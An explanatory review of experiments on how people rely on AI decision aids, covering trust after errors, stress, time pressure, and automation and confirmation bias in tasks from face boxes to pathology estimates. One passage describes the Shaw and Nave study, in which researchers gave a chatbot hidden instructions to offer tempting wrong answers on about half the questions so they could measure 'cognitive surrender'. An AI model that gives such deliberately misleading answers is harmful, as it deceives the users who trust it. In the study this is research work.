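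Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, point out that participants in that study chose which items to inspect and could not correct the aid. They also describe a 2020 study in which Honeycutt and colleagues found that letting people correct a model lowered their trust in it, but the order of its good and bad sessions made no difference. The Honeycutt study measured only the trust people reported, which may not match what they do.

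Pesenti and colleagues ran two larger experiments, published in December 2025, with 713 people in total. Participants saw blurred photographs with a box that was supposed to surround a face. They believed an AI model had placed the box, but the model was fictitious. They had six seconds per photograph to confirm the box or drag it to the right place.

In the first experiment, 359 participants saw the same 40 photographs. The model was right on 60% of the photographs, but its errors came at different times for different participants. The table shows how much participants' final boxes overlapped with the model's box when the model was wrong and the face was hard to find. It also shows how much of the true face area participants covered over the whole session.

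| Model's accuracy | First half | Second half | Overlap with wrong boxes on hard photographs | Participants' own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | 40% | 80% | 19% | 76% |
| Constant | 60% | 60% | 24% | 75% |
| Worsening | 80% | 40% | 24% | 76% |

Participants who encountered most of the errors early agreed slightly less with wrong boxes on the hard photographs. Pesenti and colleagues interpret this as a small primacy effect, in which early failures make people more careful for the rest of the session. Afterwards, the three groups rated the model's accuracy and trustworthiness nearly identically, between 3.06 and 3.13 on a seven-point scale.

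The result fits primacy, but people who remembered only the last few boxes could produce the same pattern, because the averages cover the whole session. The improving model made 12 of its 16 errors in the first half, so participants judged most of its wrong boxes soon after seeing other wrong boxes. With the worsening model, they judged most of the wrong boxes after a first half in which the model had been right 80% of the time. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare the groups on identical photographs at the end of the session.

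The second experiment made such a comparison. Its 354 participants completed two sessions of 40 photographs each. In the first session, the model was right on 40%, 60% or 80% of the photographs, depending on the participant. The researchers then told participants that the model was being updated. After five seconds, everyone began the same second session, in which the model was right on 60%.

During the first session, participants adapted to the model they had. Their boxes overlapped with the model's by 42% on average in the group with the least accurate model and 70% in the group with the most accurate. In the second session, the overlaps were 63% and 61%, not a statistically significant difference. Trust ratings did not differ either. Participants who had worked with the least accurate model were 68% accurate on wrong boxes, compared with 70% for those who had worked with the most accurate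 one, a difference that Pesenti and colleagues say may be noise.

This is good evidence that earlier errors need not damage later trust, at least when people believe that the aid has changed. It is weaker evidence about an aid they believe is unchanged, because disregarding an old record makes sense after an update. The participants could also see the photograph and correct the box themselves. A doctor often can't check a risk score that directly and may therefore depend more on the aid's reputation.

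All participants had the same six-second limit, so the experiments cannot show how it affected them. With more time, every group might have relied less on the model, or the small differences between the groups might have disappeared. The limit may not have put much pressure on participants, since they ran out of time on only about 6% to 8% of photographs.

There seems to be no experiment that varies the order of information, the level of stress and the advice of an AI aid together. The result would be hard to predict. People short of time may stop reading before the last items, which would favour early information, or they may decide on whatever is freshest in their minds, which would favour late information. Wang and colleagues cite older research in which people's beliefs depended little on which items they could recall, so forgetting alone may not cause much recency bias.

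The experiment would need to present the information in at least two orders, with the AI's advice early for some participants and late for others, and to test each order with and without stress. It would also need to record which items each participant opened. Otherwise, researchers could mistake an item that nobody had time to read for one that people read and then discounted.

### Trust after a recent error

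In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey gave the name "algorithm aversion" to people's tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is better than a human forecaster. Algorithm aversion is broader than recency bias because it can come from seeing any errors, not just recent ones. Someone who rejects an algorithm for a mistake it made a month ago isn't giving too much weight to recent evidence.

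Testing for recency requires giving people advice repeatedly. *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (Leffrang, Bösch and Müller, 2023) reports an experiment in which 87 people in Britain played the manager of a flood protection organisation. In each of ten rounds they forecast the height of a river, saw an adviser's forecast, revised their own and learned the true level. Half were told that the adviser was an algorithm and the rest that it was a human expert, but the forecasts were identical. The adviser's first forecast was so bad that following it cost a participant 30% of their starting money, while the other nine were good.

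Leffrang and colleagues expected people to turn away from the algorithm more than from the expert after the bad forecast, but found no significant difference. Between the second and tenth rounds, the weight of advice rose more for the algorithm than for the expert, by about 0.3. They suggest that recent successes are easier to remember, so people may forget an early failure.

A person without recency bias would also recover trust after nine good forecasts, because the good forecasts would then far outnumber the bad one. Participants also saw the adviser's average error over the last 34 periods with every forecast, which gave them a reason not to judge the adviser on one failure. Everyone received the bad forecast, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without it. The evidence that trust in the algorithm recovered faster is also weak, because the sample was small and the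 difference was significant at the usual 5% level only after adjusting for participants' initial expectations.

Learning how far to trust an aid resembles learning how well a symptom predicts a disease, and experiments on that kind of learning have found both recency and primacy effects. *Primacy in causal strength judgments* describes a study by López and colleagues in which people thought a symptom was more closely linked to a disease when they saw the cases where it predicted the disease well last. In 1986, Yates and Curley found that earlier information had more influence when people judged how closely two things went together.

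The harm from giving recent errors too much weight depends on how strongly people react. In the earlier example, a person is right in 80 of 100 cases and an aid is right in 90. If she has seen those 100 cases and the aid is wrong on the next one, its record drops from 90% to 89.1%, so she should hardly change her opinion of it. But suppose she considers only the last ten cases and works without the aid whenever it got three or more of them wrong. Even if the aid remains 90% accurate, this will happen about 7% of the time by chance, and she will make, on average, less than one extra mistake per 100 cases.

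If she drops the aid whenever its last ten answers include a mistake, she will work alone about 65% of the time. Her accuracy will then be about 83%, compared with 90% if she always followed the aid. The first two figures assume that she learns whether the aid was right even when she doesn't use it, and that its mistakes don't come in clusters. A run of successes can mislead her too. The aid's last ten answers will all be right about 35% of the time, and if she takes this as proof that it never fails, she may stop checking it.

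Recent results deserve more weight when the aid itself may have changed. Suppose an aid has been right in 90 of 100 cases, and an update then lowers its accuracy from 90% to 60%. If it gets six of the next ten cases right, its full record is still 96 out of 110, or 87%. Its accuracy over the last ten cases is only 60%, which gives the user good reason to start trusting her own judgement more. If she knows about the update, she should give the old record little weight, which is roughly what the participants in Pesenti and colleagues' second experiment seem to have done.

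## The argument that stress makes people lean on decision aids

The FDA's claim that automation bias increases in urgent situations is a short version of the usual argument about stress. In full, the argument has four premises:

1. Stress and time pressure reduce attention and working memory, the ability to keep information in mind and use it.
2. People with less attention and working memory check less.
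3. People who check less accept the aid's advice more often.
4. People who accept more advice make more errors.

Psychologists have studied the first two premises for decades, mostly in people who had no decision aid. Whether the last two are true depends on how accurate the aid is and when it shows its advice.

### Narrowed attention

Easterbrook (1959), in *The Effect of Emotion on Cue Utilization and the Organization of Behavior*, reviewed about 60 studies of people and animals and concluded that emotional arousal reduces the range of cues they use. In some of the studies, people did a central task, such as following a moving target, while watching for signals elsewhere. When aroused, they did better at the central task and worse at noticing the signals. Easterbrook inferred that they could still take in as much information, but concentrated on the part that seemed most relevant.

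Whether narrowed attention helps depends on the task. A little narrowing may stop the doctor in the chest-pain case from noticing the telephone, so she reads the ECG more carefully. If her attention narrows further, she may also miss what the man says about his jaw.

The theory supports the usual argument only if the aid is at the centre of attention. A "low risk" label probably is if it sits in the middle of the screen and the ECG is one click away. But if the doctor is watching the patient and a warning appears in the corner of a monitor, she is likely to miss the warning. She would then make more errors under stress because she relied on the aid too little.

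### Stress hormones and the prefrontal cortex

*Stress signalling pathways that impair prefrontal cortex structure and function* (Arnsten, 2009) explains how stress can disrupt working memory. The prefrontal cortex keeps information in mind and directs attention. In one task, a monkey must remember for several seconds where a cue appeared. Some of its prefrontal neurons keep firing after the cue disappears, which preserves the memory of the location.

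Two chemicals, noradrenaline and dopamine, regulate this firing. At the moderate levels of an alert, calm animal, noradrenaline strengthens the firing for the right location and dopamine weakens the firing for wrong ones. Under stress, the amygdala, a region involved in fear, triggers the release of much more of both. Noradrenaline then also acts on a second type of receptor, which responds only to high levels and suppresses the firing. Too much dopamine suppresses it as well, and the animal forgets the location. Drugs that block these receptors can prevent this loss.

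Too little of either chemical also harms working memory, so performance follows an upside-down U. A mild increase in arousal might therefore help a drowsy doctor but harm one who is already tense.

Arnsten also describes how stress shifts attention away from what matters for the task and toward whatever is bright, loud or moving. A flashing alert would therefore draw more of a stressed person's attention, whether or not the alert was correct.

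Much of this evidence comes from animals. *(Lack of) Effects of noradrenergic stimulation on human working memory performance* (2020) calls the animal studies the most compelling evidence for a link between noradrenaline and working memory, and found no clear effect in people. The receptor account is a plausible explanation of human errors under stress, but it can't show how large those errors are.

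### How much stress impairs thinking

*The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016) combined the results of 51 experiments, with 2,486 people in total. The table gives the average difference in performance between stressed and unstressed people, in standard deviations. Negative numbers mean that stress made performance worse.

| Ability | Effect of acute stress |
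|---|---|
| Working memory, all tasks | −0.20 |
| Working memory, most demanding tasks | −0.30 |
| Working memory, other tasks | −0.05 (not significant) |
| Switching between rules or ways of thinking | −0.30 |
| Ignoring distracting information | −0.21 |
| Stopping a habitual response | +0.30 |

The effects are small. A loss of 0.20 standard deviations would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The estimate for switching comes from only six experiments, and *Acute stress imparts a transient benefit to task-switching* (2023) reports an improvement instead.

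*Isolating Working Memory Gating Processes Under Stress* (Calderan, Gambarota and colleagues, 2025) combined 42 studies with 2,008 people and found that stress lowered accuracy in tasks that required people both to keep information in mind and to update it, but not in tasks without updating. Reading a decision aid's "low risk" label takes almost no working memory, whereas checking the label means remembering the patient's history while revising one's opinion in light of the ECG. If the pattern holds outside the laboratory, stress should make it harder to check the aid but not much harder to follow it.

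The improvement in stopping a habitual response suggests that stress could reduce reliance on decision aids, since a user who accepts advice out of habit might become better at stopping herself. But the confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 0.57, and Dang (2017), in a commentary on *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, argues that the analysis put several tasks in the wrong category. Shields (2017), in *Response*, defends the categories as based on earlier research. Arnsten, however, reports that stress leaves ingrained habits intact or strengthens them, so it is hard to predict how stress would affect a habit of accepting advice.

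Cortisol alone does not seem to explain the losses. Shields and colleagues compared their results with experiments in which people took cortisol. Taking cortisol did not impair people's ability to switch between rules or ignore distractions, although even a fairly small dose raised cortisol levels several times more than stress usually does. A study that measures only cortisol may therefore miss much of what stress does to a user.

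### When stressed people decide as well or better

A loss of working memory doesn't always lead to worse decisions. In *Exposure to acute stress enhances decision-making competence*, Shields, Lam and colleagues (2016) gave 119 students either a group version of the Trier test or a quiet reading and arithmetic task. All then took a test of everyday decision skills, such as not being swayed by how a question is worded and judging how much they knew. The stressed group averaged about 106 on a scale where the unstressed group averaged 100 with a standard deviation of 15.

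This result comes from one experiment and was only modestly significant (p = 0.038). The students took the test after a 15-minute wait, so the experiment shows how people decide after a stressful event, not during one. Scores varied more in the stressed group, which suggests that stress helped some students more than others.

Time pressure may determine whether stress harms decisions. *How does stress affect decision making?*, an Open Forum article by the researchers, describes a newer experiment in which 42 people took the Trier test. They had to decide whether any selection from a set of items could reach a target value without exceeding a weight limit. Stress had little or no effect on decision quality until the researchers combined it with time pressure. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a loss as small as those in the meta-analysis by Shields and colleagues.

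Reviews of acute stress and decision making are similarly mixed. Starcke and Brand (2012), in *Decision-making under stress*, note that the brain regions needed for good decisions are also sensitive to stress. But according to *Balancing Automatic-Controlled Behaviors and Emotional-Salience States*, their 2016 meta-analysis found significant effects only in tasks where seeking rewards and taking risks was a disadvantage. A 2024 meta-analysis of 11 studies, *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting*, found that stress did not consistently make people prefer a smaller sum of money now to a larger one later.

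How people respond to a situation may explain some of the variation. *Decisions Under Distress* distinguishes a challenge state, in which people find a situation demanding but believe they can cope, from a threat state, in which the demands seem to exceed their resources. According to Arnsten, early studies found that stress often did not impair people who felt in control, even if the control was an illusion.

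The evidence therefore supports the first premise, though the effect is modest on average and most likely when a task requires people to update what they are holding in mind.

### Keinan's experiment

The psychologist Giora Keinan tested something close to the second premise in 1987. He gave 101 students multiple-choice decision problems on a computer, with no time limit. He threatened some with electric shocks they could control and others with shocks they could not control, and did not threaten the rest.

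Students under threat more often answered before looking at all the options, and they looked at them in a less systematic order. Whether they could control the threat made no difference, unlike in the studies Arnsten describes. How the students looked through the options was also related to whether they answered correctly.

The threatened students had no deadline, so a shortage of time can't explain why they stopped early. They may have wanted to escape an unpleasant situation sooner, even if their working memory was unaffected. The relation between looking and correct answers is also only a correlation, since finding a problem hard might have made students both search badly and answer wrongly.

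Stopping early resembles the doctor's failure to open the ECG. But Keinan's students had no decision aid, so the experiment supports only the claim that people under threat check less. It did not test whose answer they accept when they check less.

### Strategies under a deadline

People can respond to a deadline by working faster, leaving out some of the information, or changing how they decide. Suppose a doctor who normally spends four minutes reading 12 items in a patient's record has only two minutes. She could spend half as long on each item, read only the six that seem most important, or stop weighing the items against each other and use a simple rule, such as admitting anyone with a new change on the ECG.

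The psychologists John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson found all three responses in 1988, when they asked people to choose between gambles under time limits. With 25 seconds, people mainly worked faster and became slightly more selective. With 15 seconds, they also focused on part of the information and changed strategy, comparing the gambles on one feature at a time. In the researchers' computer simulations, some simple rules led to better choices under a deadline than a thorough method that ran out of time.

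Following a decision aid is also a simple rule, and it is attractive because a risk score already combines several items. But a doctor who is short of time may instead check everything faster and less carefully, leave out some information, possibly including the score, or use a simple rule of her own that ignores the aid. A deadline should therefore reduce thorough checking in most people, but increase reliance only in those who choose the aid as their shortcut.

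### What people fall back on

The third premise assumes that people who don't check an aid's advice will accept it. They could instead keep an opinion they already had. This matters only when the two differ, and in those cases

share of advice accepted = c × r + (1 − c) × d

Here c is the share of disagreements that the person checks, r is the share in which the aid is right, and d is the share of unchecked disagreements in which she follows the aid. The formula assumes that a check always reveals the right answer. Less checking then raises acceptance only if d is greater than r, meaning that people follow the aid more often without checking than they would after checking.

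In the earlier example, the aid is right 90% of the time and the person 80%, with independent errors and two possible answers. In 1,000 cases they disagree on 260, and the aid is right on 180 of those. The table shows what happens if she normally checks half of the disagreements but stress makes her check none.

| Without a check, she | Advice accepted, of 260 | Wrong advice accepted, of 80 | Right advice rejected, of 180 |
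|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the aid | Rises from 220 to 260 | Rises from 40 to 80 | Stays at 0 |
| Follows the aid half the time | Falls from 155 to 130 | Rises from 20 to 40 | Rises from 45 to 90 |
| Always keeps her own answer | Falls from 90 to 0 | Stays at 0 | Rises from 90 to 180 |

Her errors double in every row, but she relies more on the aid only in the first. In the middle row, an experiment that contained only wrong advice would make her acceptance seem to double under stress, although she accepts less advice overall.

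The timing of the advice should affect which row applies. In an advice-first design, people often have no answer of their own when the aid's answer appears, so they are more likely to fall back on the aid, and stress should increase overreliance. In a judgement-first design, they have already given an answer and can avoid further work by keeping it, so stress should mainly increase underreliance, and total acceptance may fall. A fair test would use the same cases and stressor in both designs, because the expected change is different in each.

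These predictions are about averages, and the order of advice won't always determine what people fall back on. In the 2026 study of ear images, clinicians gave their own diagnosis first and still accepted 79% of the recommendations that contradicted it. They may have looked at the images again, but some may have treated the AI as the safer choice. The reverse could happen in the chest-pain case, where the doctor sees the score without first recording an opinion but could still fall back on her suspicion of a strained muscle.

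She might also follow a department routine instead of either answer, such as keeping every patient with chest pain for a second troponin test. If Arnsten is right that stress preserves well-practised responses, a doctor trained in that routine may follow it under stress whatever the screen shows. But if a doctor has approved hundreds of scores without opening the ECG, stress may make her approve the next one the same way.

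### When more acceptance means fewer errors

The fourth premise fails when the aid is more accurate than the person and she cannot check. In the table, a person who checks nothing makes 180 errors in the cases where she and the aid disagree if she keeps her own answers, and 80 if she follows the aid. If stress moved her from keeping her own answers (the last row) to following the aid (the first row), she would make more commission errors but 100 fewer errors in total.

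People who accept a decision aid's answers more often under stress could be responding sensibly to their own lower accuracy. Suppose stress lowers a user's accuracy from 80% to 70% while the aid's stays at 90%. When they disagree, the aid is now right 79% of the time, up from 69%, so the user should be more willing to accept its answer.

But the aid may also be less accurate in a crisis, since it may handle stressful situations badly. An unusual patient can alarm a doctor and also differ from the patients whose records the developers used to build it. If the aid is right in only 60% of alarming cases and the doctor is still right in 80%, the aid will be right in 27% of their disagreements. Its average accuracy would then be a poor guide to whether people should follow it under stress.

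Stress might also make people worse at choosing which advice to reject. *Hydrocortisone decreases metacognitive efficiency independent of perceived stress* (2020) found that the drug form of cortisol reduced how well people's confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones. A user who loses some of this ability could follow the aid as often as before, but in the wrong cases.

Even when all four premises are true, the effect can be small. Suppose stress reduces checking by 10 percentage points, people who don't check are 50 points more likely to accept wrong advice than people who do, and the aid is wrong in 10% of cases. Stress then adds 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.005 commission errors per case, or one in 200 cases. That could matter a great deal in a hospital, but it would be hard to detect in an experiment with 20 cases per person.

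### Predictions for confirmation and recency bias

The argument is less developed for the other two biases. For confirmation bias, it would probably start from how hard it is to keep two explanations in mind at once. A stressed doctor might stick with the diagnosis of a strained muscle and stop looking for signs of heart trouble, much as Keinan's students answered before they had seen every option.

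There is some evidence that stress makes people slower to give up what they have learned. Neuroscience News' *Stress Diminishes Our Capacity to Sense New Dangers* describes an experiment in which people learned that one image came with electric shocks and another was safe. When the researchers switched the two, stressed people were less likely to change their responses. The main measure was a bodily reaction to threat, which is very different from revising a diagnosis, but the result is consistent with the idea that stress makes people hold on to old beliefs.

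If stress strengthens confirmation bias, however, it should sometimes weaken automation bias. When an aid contradicts users, automation bias favors the aid's answer and confirmation bias favors their own, so the effect of stress depends on which bias changes more. When the aid agrees with them, both biases make them less likely to look for more evidence. The clearest prediction is therefore that stress will increase false confirmation, in which users keep a wrong answer because the aid agreed with it. Researchers could test this by counting how often people search for more evidence after the aid agrees with their wrong answer.

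The premises imply different effects on recency bias. If stress makes people forget earlier facts, the last item should count for more, but if it makes them stop early, they may never see the last item. The results of Calderan and colleagues suggest a third possibility. Stress seems to impair updating, and a recency effect in the belief-adjustment model requires people to revise their opinion strongly after each new item. If stress made the doctor less sensitive to both the jaw pain and the low score, their order would matter less.

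## Experiments on time pressure

Most experiments on stress and decision aids test time pressure alone, because a deadline is easier to create than fear or fatigue. *Offloading Score* (2026), which proposes a measure of how much people rely on AI tools, calls the evidence that time pressure increases reliance "robust" and cites seven studies. To test the measure, the researchers gave 20 people one hour for a programming task and 20 others four hours. Based on that evidence, they expected a valid measure to show more reliance in the one-hour group.

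The evidence on time pressure is mixed, partly because "reliance" can mean several things. Under a deadline, people may shift their judgments further towards an aid's advice, follow wrong advice more often, or make more mistakes overall, and any of these can happen without the others.

### Pathologists and a ten-second countdown

One experiment with pathologists produced data on all three biases. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) used it to count negative consultations, in which wrong advice leads someone to abandon a correct judgement. Rosbach and colleagues also analysed the data for false confirmation, and *Stuck on Suggestions* added an analysis of anchoring in 2026.

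The participants were 28 professionals, 25 of them pathologists, and just over half had more than 15 years of experience. They estimated what percentage of the cells in an image of stained tissue were tumour cells. Pathologists routinely make this estimate before genetic tests, which need a minimum share of tumour cells to work. If they overestimate the share, a test may miss a mutation and lead to the wrong treatment.

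Participants judged 20 images alone. Two weeks later they judged the same images with an AI model, which gave a percentage and marked the cells it had counted. The researchers used a real model so that its errors would be realistic. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others.

In each round, ten of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The researchers first calculated that entering an estimate would take about seven seconds, but testers found this limit too short. Ten seconds was the average time of the fastest testers. After three-quarters of the time, the screen blurred the image and the AI's output. Participants could still enter an estimate after the countdown ended, so the countdown limited their view of the image more than their time to answer.

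| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error alone | 13.55 points | 15.29 points |
| Average error with AI | 11.74 points | 12.23 points |
| Negative consultations | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases | 19.42 points | 27.79 points |
| Reliance on the AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

Participants who used the AI under the countdown were more accurate than they had been when working alone without a countdown. Practice may explain part of this improvement, because everyone used the AI in the second round. The countdown added 1.74 points to the average error when participants worked alone and 0.49 points when they had the AI, but the difference between these two increases was not statistically significant.

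The researchers counted negative consultations using a cutoff of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one type of genetic test. They called an estimate correct if it was on the same side of the cutoff as the true value. Participants crossed the cutoff to agree with the AI in 67 of 560 estimates, of which 29 were corrections and 38 were negative consultations. By this count, the AI did slightly more harm than good, even though it reduced the average error. The count doesn't measure the size of a change, so it includes a move from 26% to 24% but not one from 80% to 40%.

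The countdown had no measured effect on the number of negative consultations, but an experiment of this size could easily miss a real one. If we treat the estimates as independent, the data are compatible with a rise or fall of about four percentage points from the observed rate of 7%.

The errors in those cases were larger under the countdown, which Rosbach and colleagues interpret as more severe automation bias. They did not test the difference for statistical significance because there were so few cases. A rough calculation from their figures gives a difference of 8.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to 21. The larger errors may therefore be due to chance.

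The increase in reliance from 0.48 to 0.54 has stronger statistical support (p = 0.017). The two earlier papers report it as 0.49 to 0.55. *Stuck on Suggestions* also divides participants into four levels of experience. More experienced people relied on the AI less, and the difference between neighbouring levels was about as large as this increase. Only two participants had under five years of experience, so the experiment provides little evidence about beginners.

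### The missing comparison group

No group judged the images twice without AI, so we don't know how much participants' estimates would have changed without it. The reliance score counts a change in either direction as reliance, so someone who ignores the AI will still score above zero unless they give exactly the same estimate two weeks later.

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 30% and the AI's figure is 40%. She ignores the AI, but her second estimate happens to differ from her first by 3 points. If she says 33%, she has moved 3 points and is 7 from the AI's figure, so her reliance score is 3 / (3 + 7) = 0.30. If she says 27%, it is 3 / (3 + 13) = 0.19. The average is 0.24. If her second estimate differs by 6 points instead, her score is 0.60 when she says 36% and 0.27 when she says 24%. The average is then 0.44, nearly twice as high, although she still ignored the AI.

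The countdown probably made estimates less consistent in this way. Each participant saw it with the same ten images in both rounds, so both estimates of those images were hurried. The reliance score could have risen because participants used the AI more, because their estimates were less consistent, or both.

Participants may also have moved towards the truth without the AI's help. A pathologist whose first estimate was unusually bad will probably do better on a second attempt, and if the AI is right, this will look like following its advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* compares the influence of good and bad advice. The AI's figure had a weight of 0.74 in the final estimate when it was closer to the truth than the participant's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. The researchers conclude that even poor advice influenced people. But the good-advice group contains more of the first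 estimates that were far from the truth, so some of the difference between the two weights would probably have appeared without any AI.

A comparison group that judged the images twice without seeing the AI's figure could have measured these effects. If their judgments had also moved further toward that figure under the countdown, the researchers could have subtracted this movement from the change in the main group.

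### Anchoring and false confirmation under the countdown

*Stuck on Suggestions* measures anchoring by how strongly each participant's own first estimate and the AI's figure predicted the final estimate. Without the countdown, the weights were 0.57 for the participant's first estimate and 0.41 for the AI's figure. With the countdown, they were 0.50 and 0.48. The researchers conclude that time pressure strengthened anchoring on the AI's figure.

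Less consistent first estimates would also produce this pattern, because they would be worse predictors of the final ones. If the shift towards the AI was real, it may have been sensible. The formula for the best weight of advice gives an adviser more weight when people's own errors grow. The pathologists' average error without the AI rose from 13.55 to 15.29 points under the countdown. If the AI was typically 13.55 points out and its errors were independent of theirs, the best weight for its advice rose from 0.50 to 0.56, about as much as the observed weight did.

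Rosbach and colleagues expected time pressure to increase confirmation bias too, but their results suggested a decrease. They examined cases in which the first estimate, the AI's estimate and the final estimate were all too high or all too low, with the final estimate off by more than five points. They tested whether participants' final estimates were closer to the AI's when their first estimates had been closer to it. For each extra point between the first estimate and the AI's, the final estimate was 0.65 points further from the AI's without the countdown and 0.56 points further with it. They interpret the lower figure as weaker false confirmation, and suggest that automation bias may have become dominant.

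This measure can't separate the two biases. Someone who always moves 35% of the way towards advice, whether or not it is close to their own view, will end 0.65 points further from the AI for each extra point of initial distance. If they always move 44% of the way, the figure is 0.56 points. We would therefore expect the change from 0.65 to 0.56 if participants moved further towards all advice.

Rosbach and colleagues also calculated separate weights for near and distant advice, which avoids this problem. When the AI's figure was within 15 points of a participant's wrong first estimate, it had a weight of 0.60 and the participant's estimate had 0.25. When the AI's figure was further away, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47. Participants were also more confident after near advice, averaging 3.87 out of 5 compared with 3.24 after distant advice. This is better evidence of confirmation bias, although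 it is hard to separate the influence of two numbers that are close together. Near cases, unlike distant ones, were also counted only if the AI and the participant were wrong in the same direction.

They did not repeat this comparison with and without the countdown, so we still don't know whether time pressure weakens false confirmation. Older research on people without AI aids doesn't answer the question either. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2007 study in which criminal investigators relied more on their existing beliefs under time pressure, and an experiment on legal judgements with a similar result. But they also cite a study of software testers in which time pressure did not significantly increase the use of tests that favoured the testers' expectations.

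### Advice before or after a person's own judgement

If people fall back on the answer they already have, a deadline should increase overreliance when the advice comes first and reduce it when people judge first. Rieger and Manzey (2022), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, varied this order across two experiments on luggage screening. Participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray image. Some worked alone, while others had a highly reliable or less reliable aid.

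In the first experiment, the aid gave its advice before people inspected the image. The shorter time limit made people less accurate whether or not they had an aid. In the second experiment, the advice came after the inspection, and the shorter limit harmed only those who worked without an aid. People with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done by itself.

The time limit in the second experiment applied to the inspection, which may explain why the result seems to contradict the prediction. People who had just inspected an image could have kept their own opinion, but someone who had only 4.5 seconds to look at a suitcase may have had a weak opinion and good reason to prefer the aid's. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites these experiments as evidence that people rely less on automation when time is short. If so, people in the second experiment did not follow the aid more often overall,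 and the protection may have come from choosing better when to follow it.

Rieger and Manzey later used a simulated medical task in which people searched images for a target. With the aid, time pressure no longer reduced people's performance, but they used the aid badly and still did worse than it did alone.

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues compared the two orders more directly in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023, presented at a conference in 2024). Participants acted as doctors for sick aliens. For each alien, they used a list of symptoms and a set of rules to work out which of several medicines treated the most symptoms. A second-best medicine earned half marks.

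The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. It also gave a reason that participants could check against the rules. Some participants saw the recommendation at once, some saw it after giving their own answer, some had no AI, and the rest had a mixture of these conditions. Under time pressure, participants saw a 60-second timer for each alien. The timer turned red and kept counting if they went over.

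Swaroop and colleagues measured overreliance as the share of the AI's second-best and wrong recommendations that participants gave as their own answer. In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. When the advice came first, overreliance was 51% without timers and 56% with them, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

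Alternating between timed and untimed work may have hidden a larger effect, because participants who had worked with timers kept working quickly after the timers disappeared. Any experiment that tests the same people with and without a deadline may therefore underestimate the deadline's effect. This includes the experiment on pathologists, in which half the participants began each round with the countdown.

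The second experiment avoided this problem by giving each of 316 people a single 20-minute session, either with timers or without.

| | Overreliance, no timers → timers | Accuracy score, no timers → timers | Seconds per alien, no timers → timers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 |
| Advice first | 41% → 59% | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 |
| Judgement first | 36% → 44% | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 |
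| Mixture | 50% → 44% | 73% → 73% | 76 → 54 |

The rise in overreliance was significant when people saw the advice first (p = 0.008). When they made their own judgement first, the rise was smaller and only marginally significant. This partly supports the prediction, although overreliance was predicted to fall in this condition. Based on the published standard errors, the difference of 10 percentage points between the two rises could easily be due to chance.

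Some of this overreliance may also have been a sensible way to save time. If the AI suggested a second-best medicine, a participant could quickly confirm that it worked, get half marks and move to the next alien. Among people who saw the advice first, those with timers treated aliens almost twice as fast as those without, and their accuracy score was only 3 points lower. Over a 20-minute session, they would have scored roughly 22 points, compared with 12 for the slower group. Whether the extra speed is worth the lower accuracy depends on how much harm a wrong medicine does and what happens to the patients who are still waiting.

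Without AI, the timers lowered the accuracy score by 15 points. Advice from an imperfect AI therefore seems to have prevented most of the drop in accuracy from time pressure, even though people followed more of its bad advice.

Swaroop and colleagues also describe a study by Cao and colleagues, in which people always gave their own answer before seeing the AI's advice. The study separated two kinds of time pressure. Giving people less time to look at a case before answering did not consistently increase their reliance on the AI. Reliance usually fell when they had less time to reconsider after seeing the advice, which fits the idea that people in a hurry keep the answer they already have. Swaroop and colleagues timed both stages in their own experiment and suggested 20 seconds for the second, so the two kinds of pressure may have had opposing effects.

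### A chatbot that people could choose to consult

In all these experiments the advice appeared whether or not people wanted it, but Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, let people decide whether to ask for it. Across three experiments, a total of 1,372 people answered seven questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example of such a question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10.

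Participants could consult a version of ChatGPT within the survey. Hidden instructions made it give the tempting wrong answer to about half the questions, chosen at random, and the right answer to the rest, each with a short explanation. Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer without critical thought "cognitive surrender", and argue that it goes further than automation bias because people stop reasoning for themselves.

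The first experiment had 359 participants and no time limit. People without the chatbot answered 45.8% of questions correctly. People with it answered 71.0% correctly when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They opened the chat on only about half of the questions, so these averages understate the effect of using it. If the chatbot had no effect when unopened, wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 27 percentage points on the questions where people opened the chat.

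People who opened the chatbot followed its wrong advice 79.8% of the time. This figure overstates the harm, because many people would have given the same wrong answers without the chatbot. Access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

The second experiment tested time pressure. Of 485 people, 228 had 30 seconds for each question and 257 had no limit. Everyone could use the chatbot on every question except one, placed at random, which measured how well they did alone.

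| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the chat | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed right advice after opening it | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed wrong advice after opening it | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Correct without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Correct with the chatbot available | 51.9% | 38.9% |

According to the paper, people followed wrong advice 2.3 percentage points less often with the time limit than without it. Press accounts differ on whether the limit made them follow it more often. They also followed right advice less often with the limit, and that drop was larger, but the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant (p = 0.102).

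The accuracy figures may have caused the confusion. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy on questions with wrong advice fell from 20.4% to 12.1% under the time limit. But accuracy without the chatbot also fell under the limit, so this drop does not show that people trusted the chatbot more.

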